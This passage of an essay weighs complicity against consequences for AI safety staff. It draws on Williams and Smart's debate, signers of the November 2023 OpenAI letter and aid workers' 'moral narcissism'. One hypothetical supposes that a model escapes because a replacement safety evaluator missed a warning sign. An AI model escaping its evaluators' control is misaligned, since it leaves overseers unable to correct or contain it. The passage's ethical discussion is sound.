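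Stated reservations can solve the problem of honesty. A signer in November 2023 might have written:

"I do not trust Sam Altman to run OpenAI without strong oversight. I am asking for his return because I think the staff will otherwise go to Microsoft, which I expect to be less careful. The new board should be independent of him."

The statement has to reach the same people as the signature, which a note to friends or an explanation in court two and a half years later would not do. News reports tend to give the number of signatures and leave out the qualifications. "Pacing the Frontier" printed signers' comments beside their names. Where organisers refuse to do this, a separate letter is a better choice.

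Reservations do not make the signer less complicit, though. The signature still strengthens the leader, and the reservations may make it more effective, because "even his critics want him back" can persuade people who would ignore an admirer. But they also put the signer's conditions on public record. If the new board had turned out to be weak, colleagues could have quoted the statement above against Altman, and the signer could have objected without seeming to change sides.

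### The case against clean hands

J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the utilitarian half of the book with Williams, thought moralists who put rules above consequences had to answer a charge of heartlessness, because they seem to care more about obeying a rule than about preventing avoidable suffering. If a safety evaluator resigns to avoid complicity, and a model then escapes because the replacement missed a warning sign, other people suffer for the sake of the evaluator's clear conscience. Williams accepted that the families of the dead villagers could truthfully tell Jim, "You could have prevented it".

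Williams also considered the accusation that refusing in a case like Jim's is "self-indulgent squeamishness". He answered that Jim's horror is more than an unpleasant feeling, because it expresses a judgement that killing the villager would be wrong, and calling it squeamish does not show that the judgement is mistaken. This is a fair reply, but a strong feeling does not show that the judgement is correct either, and Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot.

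Aid workers often face this problem because they have to work alongside people responsible for serious wrongs. In *He who helps the guilty, shares the crime* (2018), Buth and colleagues warn that worry about complicity can turn into "moral narcissism". In their definition, as quoted by BioEdge, people implicated in wrongdoing may focus more on "their image as self-consciously good actors" than on those they could help. A researcher who resigns mainly to feel innocent would fit this description. People who stay can also be vain if they imagine, as Lösener seems to have done, that everything depends on them.

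The two sides disagree less about AI safety staff than their examples suggest. A consequentialist has no reason to defend someone who stays for years and changes nothing, and Williams's argument gives evaluators little reason to leave if they believe in the work and their managers act on the results. The two sides still disagree about someone in George's position, such as a pretraining researcher who thinks nobody should build the technology and stays only because a more eager person would take over. A consequentialist would tell that researcher to stay if the replacement would do more harm. Williams would say that the researcher's own conviction bears on what they should do, and more information about the replacement would not settle the disagreement.
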